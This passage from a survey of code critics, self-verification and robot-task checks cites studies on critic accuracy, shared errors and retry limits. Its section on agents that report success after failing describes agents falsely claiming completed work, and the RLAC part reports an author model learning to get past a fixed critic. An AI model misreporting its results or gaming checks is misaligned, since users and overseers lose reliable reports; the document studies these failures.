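| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

Fine-tuning made the critic's verdicts much more accurate, raising its average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 61.2 to 68.6, yet the model writing the code solved no more problems than before. Reinforcement learning then raised the F1 score only to 69.1 but made the critic's advice much more useful. A critic can evidently become better at recognising wrong programs without becoming better at explaining how to repair them.

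Five rounds with the fully trained critic brought the share of problems solved to 16.24%. When GPT-4o wrote the code, one round of CTRL's critiques raised the score on CodeContests from 20.61% to 23.03%, but on LiveCodeBench the untrained Qwen critic helped more than the trained one.

CTRL can reward a critique that contains false statements, as long as the revision passes. *RLAC* (2025) rewards the critic only for claims that an outside check confirms. The critic reads a program and proposes a test case that the program is likely to fail, and a validator runs the test. A reward of 1 goes to the critic if the program fails and to the model that wrote the program if it passes, and the other model receives 0. Both models train on the results, so the critic has to look for new weaknesses as the other model removes old ones.

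Training with RLAC raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over several coding benchmarks from 55.1% to 56.6%. Training with complete sets of tests gave 55.9%, and training with a reward model learned from about 300,000 pairs of programs gave 55.3%. RLAC ran 192,000 tests during training, compared with 7.86 million for the complete sets, though much of the reduction came from RLAC using 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000.

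When the researchers froze the critic and trained only the author, the share of the critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. When they kept training the critic too, the share stayed above 39%. The author's final score on HumanEval was 92.1% with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one. These scores differ by only two exercises, so the fall in detection is better evidence that an author model learns to get past a fixed critic. The validator's verdicts also matter. When the researchers replaced them with random ones in a parallel experiment on writing biographies, the author model became slightly less accurate than it was before training.

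*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) examines which parts of reinforcement learning are needed to train a code judge. Each judge is given two to five programs for the same contest problem and must pick the only one that passes all the tests, without running any code. Guessing would succeed about 32% of the time. The largest judge, with 14 billion parameters, was right 88.0% of the time when the wrong programs failed at least half of the tests, but only 66.8% of the time when they passed 70% to 90% of them. The researchers also altered the programs in ways that tend to bias language-model judges, making the wrong ones look better and the correct ones look worse. This lowered accuracy in the easier case from 88.0% to 83.7%.

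They then left out one part of the training at a time. The figures are averages over four test sets.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Without long reasoning before the answer | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| On a fixed set of old answers instead of the judge's new ones | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| On correct answers only | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |

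The small judge depended most on training with its own new answers, and the large one on long reasoning. The version without long reasoning also had a much smaller limit on answer length. Under that limit, the large reasoning judge scored 62.7%, so most of its advantage came from being allowed to reason for longer. These figures are not acceptance rates, since judging a list known to contain one correct program is easier than grading a single program.

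A critic's good results on benchmarks may not carry over to ordinary work. OpenHands, which makes a coding agent, trained a small critic to score an agent's whole working session. *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) evaluates it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. A critic trained on benchmark results had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48 on real sessions. Training on whether the code survived in users' projects raised this to 0.69, although code can survive without being correct.

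### Correct programs that critics reject

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python exercises, each with a correct and a buggy program, and asked whether each program met the requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a fix as well. The models could not run the code. On average, they rejected 41.9% of the correct programs when asked for a verdict alone and 60.7% when asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. The share of buggy programs they accepted fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. GPT-4o changed the most, and on the MBPP benchmark its rejection rate for correct programs rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

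In 48.2% of the mistaken rejections, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. In 14.1% it invented a requirement, in 13.2% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" instead of "at most", and in 11.7% it misread the task. It is unclear why also asking for an explanation and a fix should make mistaken rejections more common. The longest prompt asks for the verdict first, so a model that answers straight away decides before writing the explanation. The request for a fix may suggest that something is broken, and Farrag mentions models' tendency to agree with the premise of a request as a possible cause.

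Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models and found serious faults in the original data. The 533 pairs of programs from MBPP covered only 91 tasks, so one program wrongly labelled correct could count against a model several times. More than half of the buggy MBPP programs did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the models were told to ignore in the prompt. Some of the programs labelled correct were wrong. Farrag checked the labels against stronger tests, then examined disputed programs individually and found defects in 79 programs that had passed those tests.

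| Models and labels | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| The same six, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| The same six, disputed labels settled individually | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The lower two rows also include Java programs. The figures in the last row may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. Even so, the newer models do much better than the old figures indicate, and many of their apparent mistakes were correct rejections. Asking for an explanation and a fix still increased false negatives, but by about two percentage points rather than nineteen. The models also differed greatly. With the longest prompt and the labels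 in the third row, GPT-6 Luna rejected 27.4% of the correct programs and GLM 5.3 Flash only 5.2%.

When most programs are correct, even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of rejections wrong. Farrag calculates that if 10 programs in 100 are buggy, about a third of the programs rejected under the longest prompt would be correct, given its false-alarm rate of 5.9%.

Jin and Chen's remedy is to run the fix that the critic proposes. When a model rejects a program, their filter runs the program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates:

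- If both pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to accept.
- If the original passes and the fix fails, the critic has damaged a working program, and the filter again accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter relies on the benchmark's tests alone and asks the critic again, up to twice. The rejection stands if this settles nothing.

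With the filter, the average share of correct programs rejected fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. Acceptance of buggy programs rose slightly in most settings. The result has two problems. Anyone who has the benchmark's tests could grade the program with them directly. Farrag also found that the released code defined the MBPP tests but never called them, so any MBPP program that loaded without an error "passed".

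Farrag ran the filter again with working tests. It reversed 62 of 195 rejections of supposedly correct Python programs, which lowered the rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6% and raised the acceptance of buggy programs from 0.8% to 1.2%. The filter worked just as well with only the examples in the task statement, so it can help where no hidden tests exist. One reason it could not reverse more rejections is that the critics were often right. In 64 cases the fix and the original gave different outputs on an input that the task allowed, and the task statement supported the fix in 57 cases and the original in two.

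### Wrong programs that critics accept

The newer models in Farrag's study accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs. But these were short functions with planted bugs, most of which caused ordinary tests to fail. A critic is more useful if it can catch wrong programs that pass the tests.

Zhang had two much stronger models review wrong MBPP programs written by models with 1 to 1.3 billion parameters, alongside correct programs, without running any of them. The wrong programs had all passed the original tests. GPT-5.6 separated them from the correct ones with an AUC of about 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about 0.89, so both models caught many errors that the tests had missed.

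The results were much worse when strong models had written the programs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an AUC of 0.62 on its own wrong programs that passed the tests, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro had 0.64 on its own. To check whether the models were lenient toward their own code, Zhang also had each judge the other's programs. The AUCs for all four combinations were between 0.59 and 0.64. The comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small difference between judging a model's own code and the other's, but the programs themselves seem to be the main difficulty. Truthfully telling DeepSeek that it had written the code made it relatively harsher on its own wrong programs.

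This was an exploratory test of two models on one benchmark, and neither model was among the strongest available. The scores may also overstate their ability. About four fifths of the wrong programs came from tasks with no correct program in the sample, so a judge could score above chance by recognising which tasks had weak tests, without recognising which programs were wrong.

The contrast probably arises because the tests have already removed a strong model's obvious mistakes. The remaining errors are subtle slips and misreadings of the task that another strong model may also find plausible. Critics also do badly on deliberately deceptive code. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites a study in which a judge identified adversarial security patches with an average accuracy of only 55.4%.

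### Is judging easier than writing?

People often justify critics by saying that judging a program is easier than writing one. McAleese and colleagues say similarly that people usually find evaluating an answer faster and easier than producing one. Whether judging code is also easier for a language model depends on several premises.

One premise of the argument for critics is that a short check can settle whether an answer is correct, as it can with a completed sudoku. That holds for rejecting a program, because one failing input is enough. In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku reviewed a function for the greatest common divisor. It showed that the call for 35 and 21 leads to a call for 14 and 21, which then repeats with the same arguments, so the function never finishes. Approving a program requires ruling out every failing input, and no general method can do that for all programs. The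 argument therefore supports using critics to find bugs more than it supports trusting their approval.

Even a single failing input helps only if the critic knows the correct output, and finding that output may require solving the task. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge solutions with how well they write tests from the same task description. The models reached F1 scores of up to 0.90 when judging whether a particular solution was correct. Their tests caught at least 94% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones. Judging was easier than writing tests in this study, which suggests that a critic has a harder job if it must support its verdict with a new test.

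The argument also assumes that the error is visible to a reader. In *Aletheia*, judges trained on programs from weak models lost an average of 4.85 percentage points when stronger models had written the programs, and 14.2 points when the wrong programs were nearly right. The 4.85-point drop is only limited evidence that a weak judge can supervise a stronger model, because *Aletheia* selected wrong programs from the strong models that failed at least half of the tests, which excluded their subtlest mistakes. Zhang's wrong programs had passed the tests, and the strength of the model that wrote them appeared to matter a great deal.

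Running a program removes the need to trace it by hand for the inputs tested, but the results still have to be interpreted. When Xie and colleagues gave raw test results on CodeContests to the model that wrote the code, its score rose from 7.88% to 8.97%. When the untrained model first turned those results into a critique, the score rose to 11.76%, the same score CTRL's critic achieved without seeing any results.

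How much execution helps also depends on what the developer runs. Farrag showed the critics how each program performed on the examples in its task statement. This reduced rejections of correct programs by 1.5 percentage points. Once the disputed labels were settled, the reduction was 0.4 points and statistically uncertain. Examples in a statement are usually simple cases, and many wrong programs pass them. Farrag also let a coding agent run code while reviewing HumanEval programs. The agent used commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of them it ran only its own fix of the program, so it did not test the fault it was reporting. It accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones.

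The last assumption is that the critic does not share the author's misunderstanding. When developers have several critics vote, the critics may also share a misunderstanding with each other.

### How much several votes are worth

The robot-task generator GenSim uses three votes from a critic. Suppose that each vote has a 20% chance of approving a bad program, and that a program needs all three votes to pass. A bad program then has a 0.8% chance of passing (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if the votes' errors are independent, but a 20% chance, the same as with one vote, if the errors always coincide.

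Real critics probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 10% of bad programs fool every critic, and that each critic independently approves one in nine of the rest. Each critic still approves 20% of bad programs overall, but combining more votes can't bring the share approved below the 10% that fool every critic.

| Critics who must all approve | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
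|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 10.0% | 20% |

If a program needs every critic's approval, some correct programs will fail. When each of three critics independently rejects 10% of correct programs, together they reject 27.1%. A majority vote rejects fewer correct programs, but if each critic accepts 20% of incorrect ones, the majority would accept 10.4% of them even with independent errors.

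The best measurements of errors shared between models come from outside programming. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected with independent errors.

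Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors (0 if independent, 1 if identical). The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. If two critics had this correlation and each approved 20% of bad programs, both would approve about 10.3% of them, rather than the 4% expected if their errors were independent. But people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible answers, and the correlation for code could be quite different.

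Critics from different companies can still make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied judges that choose the better answer, and found that ten of them provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

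A second review adds somewhat more when it comes from a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the defects reported by pairs of reviews overlapped by 52.2% when both reviews came from the same model and by 37% to 46% when they came from different models. For code review, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) ran five models on 150 samples and found that they largely detected the same bugs. All five found something in 55 samples, and none found anything in 19. Neither study measured how often several critics approve the same wrong program, which is needed to calculate the value of a unanimous vote. An execution check may be a better addition than another critic, since *More Effort or a Different Model?* cites evidence that graders that run code and graders that only read it have complementary strengths and work best together.

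## Self-verification and retrying until a check passes

In self-verification, the system that wrote a program also decides whether the program succeeded. The term covers three procedures that rely on different evidence. The model may reread its code, or it may write and run its own tests. A fresh call to the same model may also judge the outcome from the state of the environment, such as the files on disk or the items a game character is carrying.

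Suppose a model misinterprets its task and writes totals.py to ignore refunds. Rereading the code is unlikely to correct the misinterpretation, and a test whose expected total also omits refunds will pass. A fresh model call that is given the order file and the printed totals might detect the error, provided it interprets the task correctly.

### How Voyager checked its own programs

Voyager is an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, built it on GPT-4 without any further training, so it could improve only by storing programs that worked. It repeats this cycle:

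1. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as mining three wood logs, based on what the character is carrying, where it is, and which tasks it has already completed or failed.
2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. Its prompt includes the five stored programs that seem most relevant.
3. The program runs in the game. Environment feedback may report that the character needs seven more iron ingots to make a chestplate. The interpreter, the software that runs the code, may report an error, such as a request for an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft.
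4. A separate GPT-4 call acts as the critic. It receives the task and the character's state after the run, decides whether the task succeeded, and suggests what to do if it failed.
5. If the critic approves, Voyager stores the program in its skill library. Otherwise, GPT-4 revises the program using all the feedback. After four rounds without approval, Voyager moves on to another task.

This critic judges the result without reading the program, unlike the critics in the previous section. That works well when the task is to make a pickaxe, because the pickaxe appears in the inventory. But the final state does not always show what caused it. One example in the critic's prompt treats rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the character killed a zombie. Flesh left over from an earlier fight would look the same, so the critic could approve a program that killed nothing.

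Wang, Xie and colleagues also told the task generator to avoid tasks that needed visual confirmation, such as placing four torches, because Voyager had no visual input and could not check them. When they had Voyager build a house, people served as the critic.

The full system found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting. Without self-verification, it found 73% fewer, the largest drop from removing any of the three kinds of feedback. The drop does not show that the critic was accurate, because removing the critic also removed its advice and left the system unable to tell when a task was finished. The system therefore spent four rounds on every task, including any it had solved in the first.

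The critic made mistakes. For example, Wang, Xie and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the character had beaten a spider. This is a false negative, because the critic rejected a program that had worked. Voyager then wastes some rounds and may lose a useful program, but it can attempt the task again later.

### When later programs build on a wrong one

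A false positive can do more lasting damage in a system like Voyager because the wrong program enters the library, where GPT-4 may later copy it or call it from a new program. If each stored program has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a new program that calls five of them has a 41% chance of depending on at least one wrong one. A later failure may expose the fault, but the feedback then concerns the new task, so GPT-4 may rewrite the new program and leave the faulty one unchanged.

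A study of ordinary software gives an idea of the size of this effect, which the Voyager experiments did not measure. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build software features in two to ten stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents never saw the results. Agents passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, but only 22.6% of the time after failing one.

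Part of that gap arises because weak agents and hard tasks produce repeated failures. Comparing agents on the same stage of the same task, which removes differences in difficulty but not in the agents' ability, gave figures of 72.6% and 29.0%. More direct evidence comes from the records of the agents' work, which three language models used to label the causes of failure. By majority vote, they traced 72.9% of failed later stages at least partly to an earlier defect. One of the researchers labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them in all 90 applicable cases.

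The agents did not notice these defects in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed the earlier error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those.

### Self-checks with and without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell when they tried.

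Running tests gives a model some outside evidence, even when it wrote the tests itself. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write up to six tests for each programming exercise. If its program failed any of them, the model wrote a short explanation of what went wrong and used it in the next attempt. The system submitted the program once it passed all the tests.

| Python benchmark | Solved in a single attempt | Solved with Reflexion | Wrong programs among those that passed the model's tests | Correct programs among those that failed them |
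|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 80% | 91% | 1.4% | 40% |
| MBPP | 80% | 77% | 16.3% | 59% |

The fourth column shows the share of accepted programs that were wrong, though Shinn and colleagues call it a false-positive rate. They blame these wrong acceptances for the lower score on MBPP. They say false negatives matter less here because the model may realise that a faulty test is wrong and keep the correct program it rejected, whereas a wrong program that passes ends the process.

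They also tried removing parts of the method on 50 difficult Rust programming exercises. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. When it explained and revised its work without tests, it solved 52%, because it could not tell which programs were already correct and broke some of them. With tests but no written explanations it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. The drop to 52% and the rise to 68% each amount to only four exercises.

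*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) examines another problem, which the last column of the table points to. On HumanEval and MBPP, most programs that failed the model's own tests were correct. Only these programs went on to repair, so most repairs started from correct code. As in Farrag's calculation, this is partly because most of the programs were correct to begin with.

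More recent agents can use a whole computer to inspect files, run commands and test their programs repeatedly. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten of them on Terminal-Bench 2.1. For each run, language models identified when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers recreated that state in a fresh environment, ran the official tests and compared the result with the agent's own conclusion.

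The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the correct ones. When they reported an error, there was one 93% of the time, but when they found no error, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. By the odds rule from the first section, a pass from such an agent multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by only about 2.3, compared with 9.5 for the imaginary grader in that section.

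Even so, continuing to work after the first complete solution raised accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points. Agents repaired about half of the errors they detected, so an agent's failed check is much more useful than a passed one.

Training can improve these checks. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the small model on the stronger model's part of the successful runs. This raised the share of tasks that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model solved from 46% to 63%. Training on the stronger model's complete runs raised the share only to 55%, possibly because those runs contained repairs of the stronger model's mistakes rather than the small model's.

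The agents in *FeatureArc* got much less information from their tests. The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. When the last run failed, 45.2% of stages still passed the hidden tests. These results probably differ from those of Luo and colleagues partly because Luo and colleagues examined the first complete solution, whereas the *FeatureArc* figures come from the end of each stage, when the agent had already fixed the faults its tests could detect.

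In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes or older than them. It had checked this by running the same test on the original code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

Among stages where the agents' checks touched every requirement, 45% still failed the hidden tests, so untested requirements don't fully explain the failures. A test can cover the right behaviour and still check for the wrong result. To see whether the hidden tests were unfair, one of the researchers examined 60 stages in which an agent's thorough checks had passed but the hidden tests had failed. In every case, the first expectation that the code failed to meet was stated in the specifications or followed from them or from the original code.

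### Agents that report success after failing

Self-verification usually ends in a report to the user, and the report can be wrong even when evidence of the failure is available to the agent. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a real session in which a developer asked an agent to recheck every part of a task and confirm that the feature worked. The agent reported that all ten parts were complete, but the developer tried the feature and immediately got an error because the database lacked a column the code needed.

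Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often this happens in two benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents handle customer-service requests by looking up and changing records, and software checks the final state of the records. Advani counted a "false success" when the agent failed but claimed in its closing message to have completed the action. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It tended to reason that the action must have worked, without checking whether it had.

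These figures are shares of failed runs. The agents succeeded in most of the 9,876 runs, and the 616 false successes were about 6% of all runs. A set of text patterns identified the false successes, and its labels matched a person's in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

The agents in the other benchmark, AppWorld, write code to operate apps for email, shopping and music. They record their own claim of success or failure in a database, so the measurement does not depend on how they word a message. In the failed runs that had such a record, agents had claimed success 67% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and the figures leave out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording a result.

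In the telephone support part of tau2-bench, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer there can inspect the device's state, so it does not have to rely on the agent's word. This suggests that a second party with access to the facts helps, although this is only one setting and it differs from the others in other ways too.

A separate judge without such access helped much less. Advani asked five language models to judge from the transcripts whether the agents had succeeded. None separated false successes from real ones with an AUC above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges gave more credit to runs that ended in confident language, whatever the outcome, and the best result came from removing the closing message. On AppWorld, three of the judges saw only a list of the agent's commands and had to separate false successes from failures that the agent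 had admitted. None had an AUC above 0.54. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, but the result is a reason to show a critic the final state, as Voyager did, rather than the agent's account of it.

### What retrying does to a leaky check

Many systems retry until a check passes, which gives wrong programs several chances to be accepted. In the hardest batch of the first section's example, 5% of programs are correct, and the grader accepts 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. On a single attempt, the grader accepts a correct program 4.75% of the time, accepts a wrong one 9.5% of the time, and rejects the program the other 85.75% of the time.

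The system makes another attempt only after a rejection. The chance that it has admitted a wrong program after n attempts is therefore

0.095 × (1 + 0.8575 + 0.8575² + … + 0.8575ⁿ⁻¹).

After four attempts, the limit Voyager used, the chance of having admitted a wrong program is 30.6%. The chance of having admitted a correct one also rises, from 4.75% to 15.3%. Two thirds of admitted programs are wrong regardless of the number of attempts, so retrying does not make the accepted programs worse on average. But it puts three times as many wrong programs in the library, on tasks where a single attempt would usually have added none.

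This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Retrying changes nothing if the model keeps submitting the same rejected program to the same tests. Feedback can raise or lower the odds, because it may help the model solve the task or only help it pass the check. The last two rows of this table use invented numbers to show both effects.

| Attempts | Correct program admitted | Wrong program admitted | Nothing admitted |
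|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.8% | 9.5% | 85.8% |
| Four independent ones | 15.3% | 30.6% | 54.1% |
| Four, with feedback that raises the chance of a correct program to 15%, 25% and then 35% | 47.8% | 24.7% | 27.4% |
| Four, with feedback that only doubles a wrong program's chance of passing after the first attempt | 14.3% | 47.7% | 38.0% |

With good feedback, most admitted programs are correct, but the system still admits a wrong program far more often than it would after one attempt. The agents that Luo and colleagues studied probably resemble the third row more than the second, since they repaired about half of the errors they found. The fourth row could describe a Voyager program that follows the critic's advice and obtains rotten flesh without fighting a zombie.

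### The ceiling on resampling

If a system keeps making independent attempts until one passes, it eventually accepts a program for every task. In the example, one third of those programs would be correct, and more computing power would not change that fraction. A stronger model that is right 40% of the time would do better with one attempt and no grader.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) generalize this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Resampling means generating new programs until one passes, and its accuracy cannot exceed the share of passing programs that are correct. To measure this limit, they accepted programs that passed HumanEval's original tests and counted them as correct if they also passed the extended EvalPlus tests. Weaker models had lower limits because a larger share of their passing programs were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, several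 of these models could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

They also found that programs that passed on later attempts were more often wrong. This can happen even if each attempt is independent, because easy tasks usually end after an attempt or two, so later attempts are mostly at hard ones.

In their mathematical model for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the exercises are easy, with an 87% chance that an attempt is correct, and the other 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The grader accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, about 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, rising to 42% on the second and 58% on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if computing costs nothing.

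Stroebl and colleagues considered a case in which a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. In that case, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they compared. When wrong programs were harmful enough, it was best to make no attempts. But the results varied between models. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with more attempts, and many more attempts were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm.

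The ceiling applies most directly to resampling without feedback, and the study did not test models that revise their work. Revision can raise the ceiling by making later attempts better than fresh ones, but it cannot fix a wrong program that has already passed the check, because the system stops there and gives the model no feedback on it.

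## How a generated robot task is checked, from syntax to human inspection

The graders discussed so far compare a program with an existing task. When a model also writes the task, there may be nothing outside the program to compare it with. In a generated robot task, one program places the objects in a simulated scene, supplies the instruction and sets the condition for a reward. If the model has misunderstood the idea for the task, the reward condition usually contains the same misunderstanding, so the task passes its own check.

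Suppose the idea is to put each block in the bowl of the same colour, but the program sets the nearest bowl as each block's target. The simulator runs without errors, and the robot moves the blocks to those bowls and receives the full reward, so nothing in the run shows that the colours should have matched.

In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of programs that models write for robots and other physical systems, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) separate three questions about a generated environment: whether it runs, whether a robot can complete the task, and whether completing it means what the author intended. They cite results for simple tasks from two generators, GenSim2 and RoboGen. For each generator, 94% of the tasks ran without errors, but the robot could solve only 78% of the GenSim2 tasks and 58% of the RoboGen tasks. These figures do not cover the third question, which is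 the hardest to check.

### What a GenSim task contains

GenSim, the robot-task generator from 2023, puts its generated tasks through a series of checks. It extends Ravens, a benchmark in which a simulated arm with a suction cup moves objects around a tabletop. Wang and colleagues started with 10 tasks written by people and used GPT-4 to generate about 120 more. For each new task, GPT-4 first writes a name, a short description and a list of objects, then chooses existing tasks as examples and writes the code.

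A task's code defines a series of goals. In one task, the robot has to fit four coloured L-shaped blocks into holes of the same colours. The code sets one goal per block, each with the position of the matching hole, a quarter of the total reward and a one-sentence instruction. GenSim also uses these goals to control the robot when it records a demonstration. A demonstration that earns full reward therefore shows that the robot can reach the targets in the code, but those targets may be wrong.

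### From syntax to a trial policy

A new task goes through up to six checks:

1. Python tries to read the code, which exposes syntax errors.
2. The simulator runs it. GPT-4's code often fails here because it refers to an object file that doesn't exist or treats a list of three dimensions as a single number.
3. The robot has to achieve every goal and collect the full reward. An object too large to stack can fail at this point.
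4. A GPT-4 critic reads the description and the code. GenSim calls it three times and accepts the task only if the calls agree.
5. Developers can train a policy, the neural network that controls the robot, on this task alone to see whether the task is learnable.
6. A person can watch a video of the demonstration and accept or reject the task.

Wang and colleagues say that tasks are already usable for training after the third check, but that a task may still be dull or repeat an earlier one, have an instruction that doesn't match the demonstration, or be too hard for a policy to learn. The later checks are meant to find these problems.

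### A critic that reads the task's code

The critic receives the new task, the names and descriptions of the tasks already in the library, and examples of earlier decisions. It must return a single True or False that covers both whether the task is interesting enough to add and whether the code matches the task's description. All three calls use the same model and prompt, with some randomness in the output, so their errors are probably far from independent.

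Wang and colleagues give an example in which the critic found a coding error. In the task "color-coordinated-insertion-rearrange", the robot has to move four coloured blocks from their starting holes to new ones so that the colours run red, blue, green and yellow from left to right. In one call, the critic rejected the task as too similar to an existing one, describing the rearrangement as a minor difference. In another, its output described the rearrangement as a useful challenge but included the objection that the code "does not seem to ensure the color order from left to right". The program placed the holes at random and added the goals in the order of a list of colours, without using the holes' positions.

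Running the program could not have exposed this error, because the robot would have put each block where the code sent it and received the full reward. The first call seems to have missed the error too. It relied on the task description, in which the blocks would be rearranged, and rejected the task only for lack of novelty. If the idea had been more original, the same call might have approved the faulty code.

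### Full reward for the wrong task

The task "color-coordinated-cylinder-stand-in-line" has instructions such as "place the red cylinder on the red stand", but its code has the robot stack as many cylinders as possible on a single block. The program has valid syntax and runs, and the robot can earn the full reward by building the stack. GenSim then records a demonstration of stacking and labels it with an instruction about a red stand.

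Wang and colleagues note that their automatic measures of task quality do not capture this problem. The critic could detect it by comparing the code with the description, and a person could see it in the video. Either would also have to choose whether to change the description or the code, since either change could make the task consistent.

*V-CAGE* (2026), a later generator, uses "silent failures" to mean code that runs without errors but misses its intended goal, as when an object slips from the robot's gripper. GenSim's third check would catch a dropped object, because the robot would miss a goal and lose part of the reward. The check cannot catch the flaw in the cylinder task, because the robot does everything the code requires.

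Another mismatch appears in a sample of generated task code in the GenSim paper. The robot has to build a pyramid in each of four zones, with red, blue, green and yellow in order from bottom to top. The code lists six positions per zone, enough for rows of three, two and one, but creates only four blocks per zone. It places the red, blue and green blocks side by side on the table and the yellow one on top of the red and blue. Someone watching the video for a few seconds would see a small pile with yellow at the top and could easily accept it.

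The next table lists the main kinds of failure that Wang and colleagues describe. The last column follows from what each check examines.

| Failure | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate tasks | Several tasks with different names all put coloured objects into coloured bowls | The critic, which sees the earlier tasks, or a comparison of the tasks' code |
| Instruction and code disagree | The cylinder task | The critic, or a person who compares the video with the instruction |
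| The code omits a motion | The description includes stacking bowls, but the code never does it | The critic or a person |
| The robot cannot perform a motion | Pushing a block into a container is unlikely to work | The demonstration |
| Noisy descriptions | A task has "obstacle-course" in its name, but this does not describe its goal | The critic or a person |
| Imbalance | Many tasks match colours, and few involve ropes | A count across the whole collection |

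The critic is supposed to compare each new task with earlier ones, so the duplicates show that a check can miss the failure it was designed to catch. Imbalance is a different problem, because every task in an unbalanced collection may be sound. It tends to grow because GPT-4 uses tasks in the library as examples for new ones. Wang and colleagues say imbalance is worse without the critic.

Training a trial policy would help with tasks that are too hard, but not with the cylinder task. The task's own code scores the policy, so a policy that learned to stack cylinders would appear to have succeeded.

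### Three people and thirty tasks

To measure how much effort human inspection takes, Wang and colleagues generated 30 tasks and asked three people with varying experience in robot simulation to judge them. These users mostly watched the videos to see whether the robot's actions matched the instructions, and did not read the code.

| User | Average time per task | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 seconds | 80% |
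| 2 | 5.1 seconds | 63% |
| 3 | 17.4 seconds | 41% |

The paper's text gives the average time as less than 10 seconds, but the average of the three times in its table is 11.8 seconds. The third user may also have judged fewer than 30 tasks, because no whole number of tasks out of 30 comes to 41%. Inspection is still quick, since at 12 seconds each, one person could watch the videos for 100 tasks in 20 minutes.

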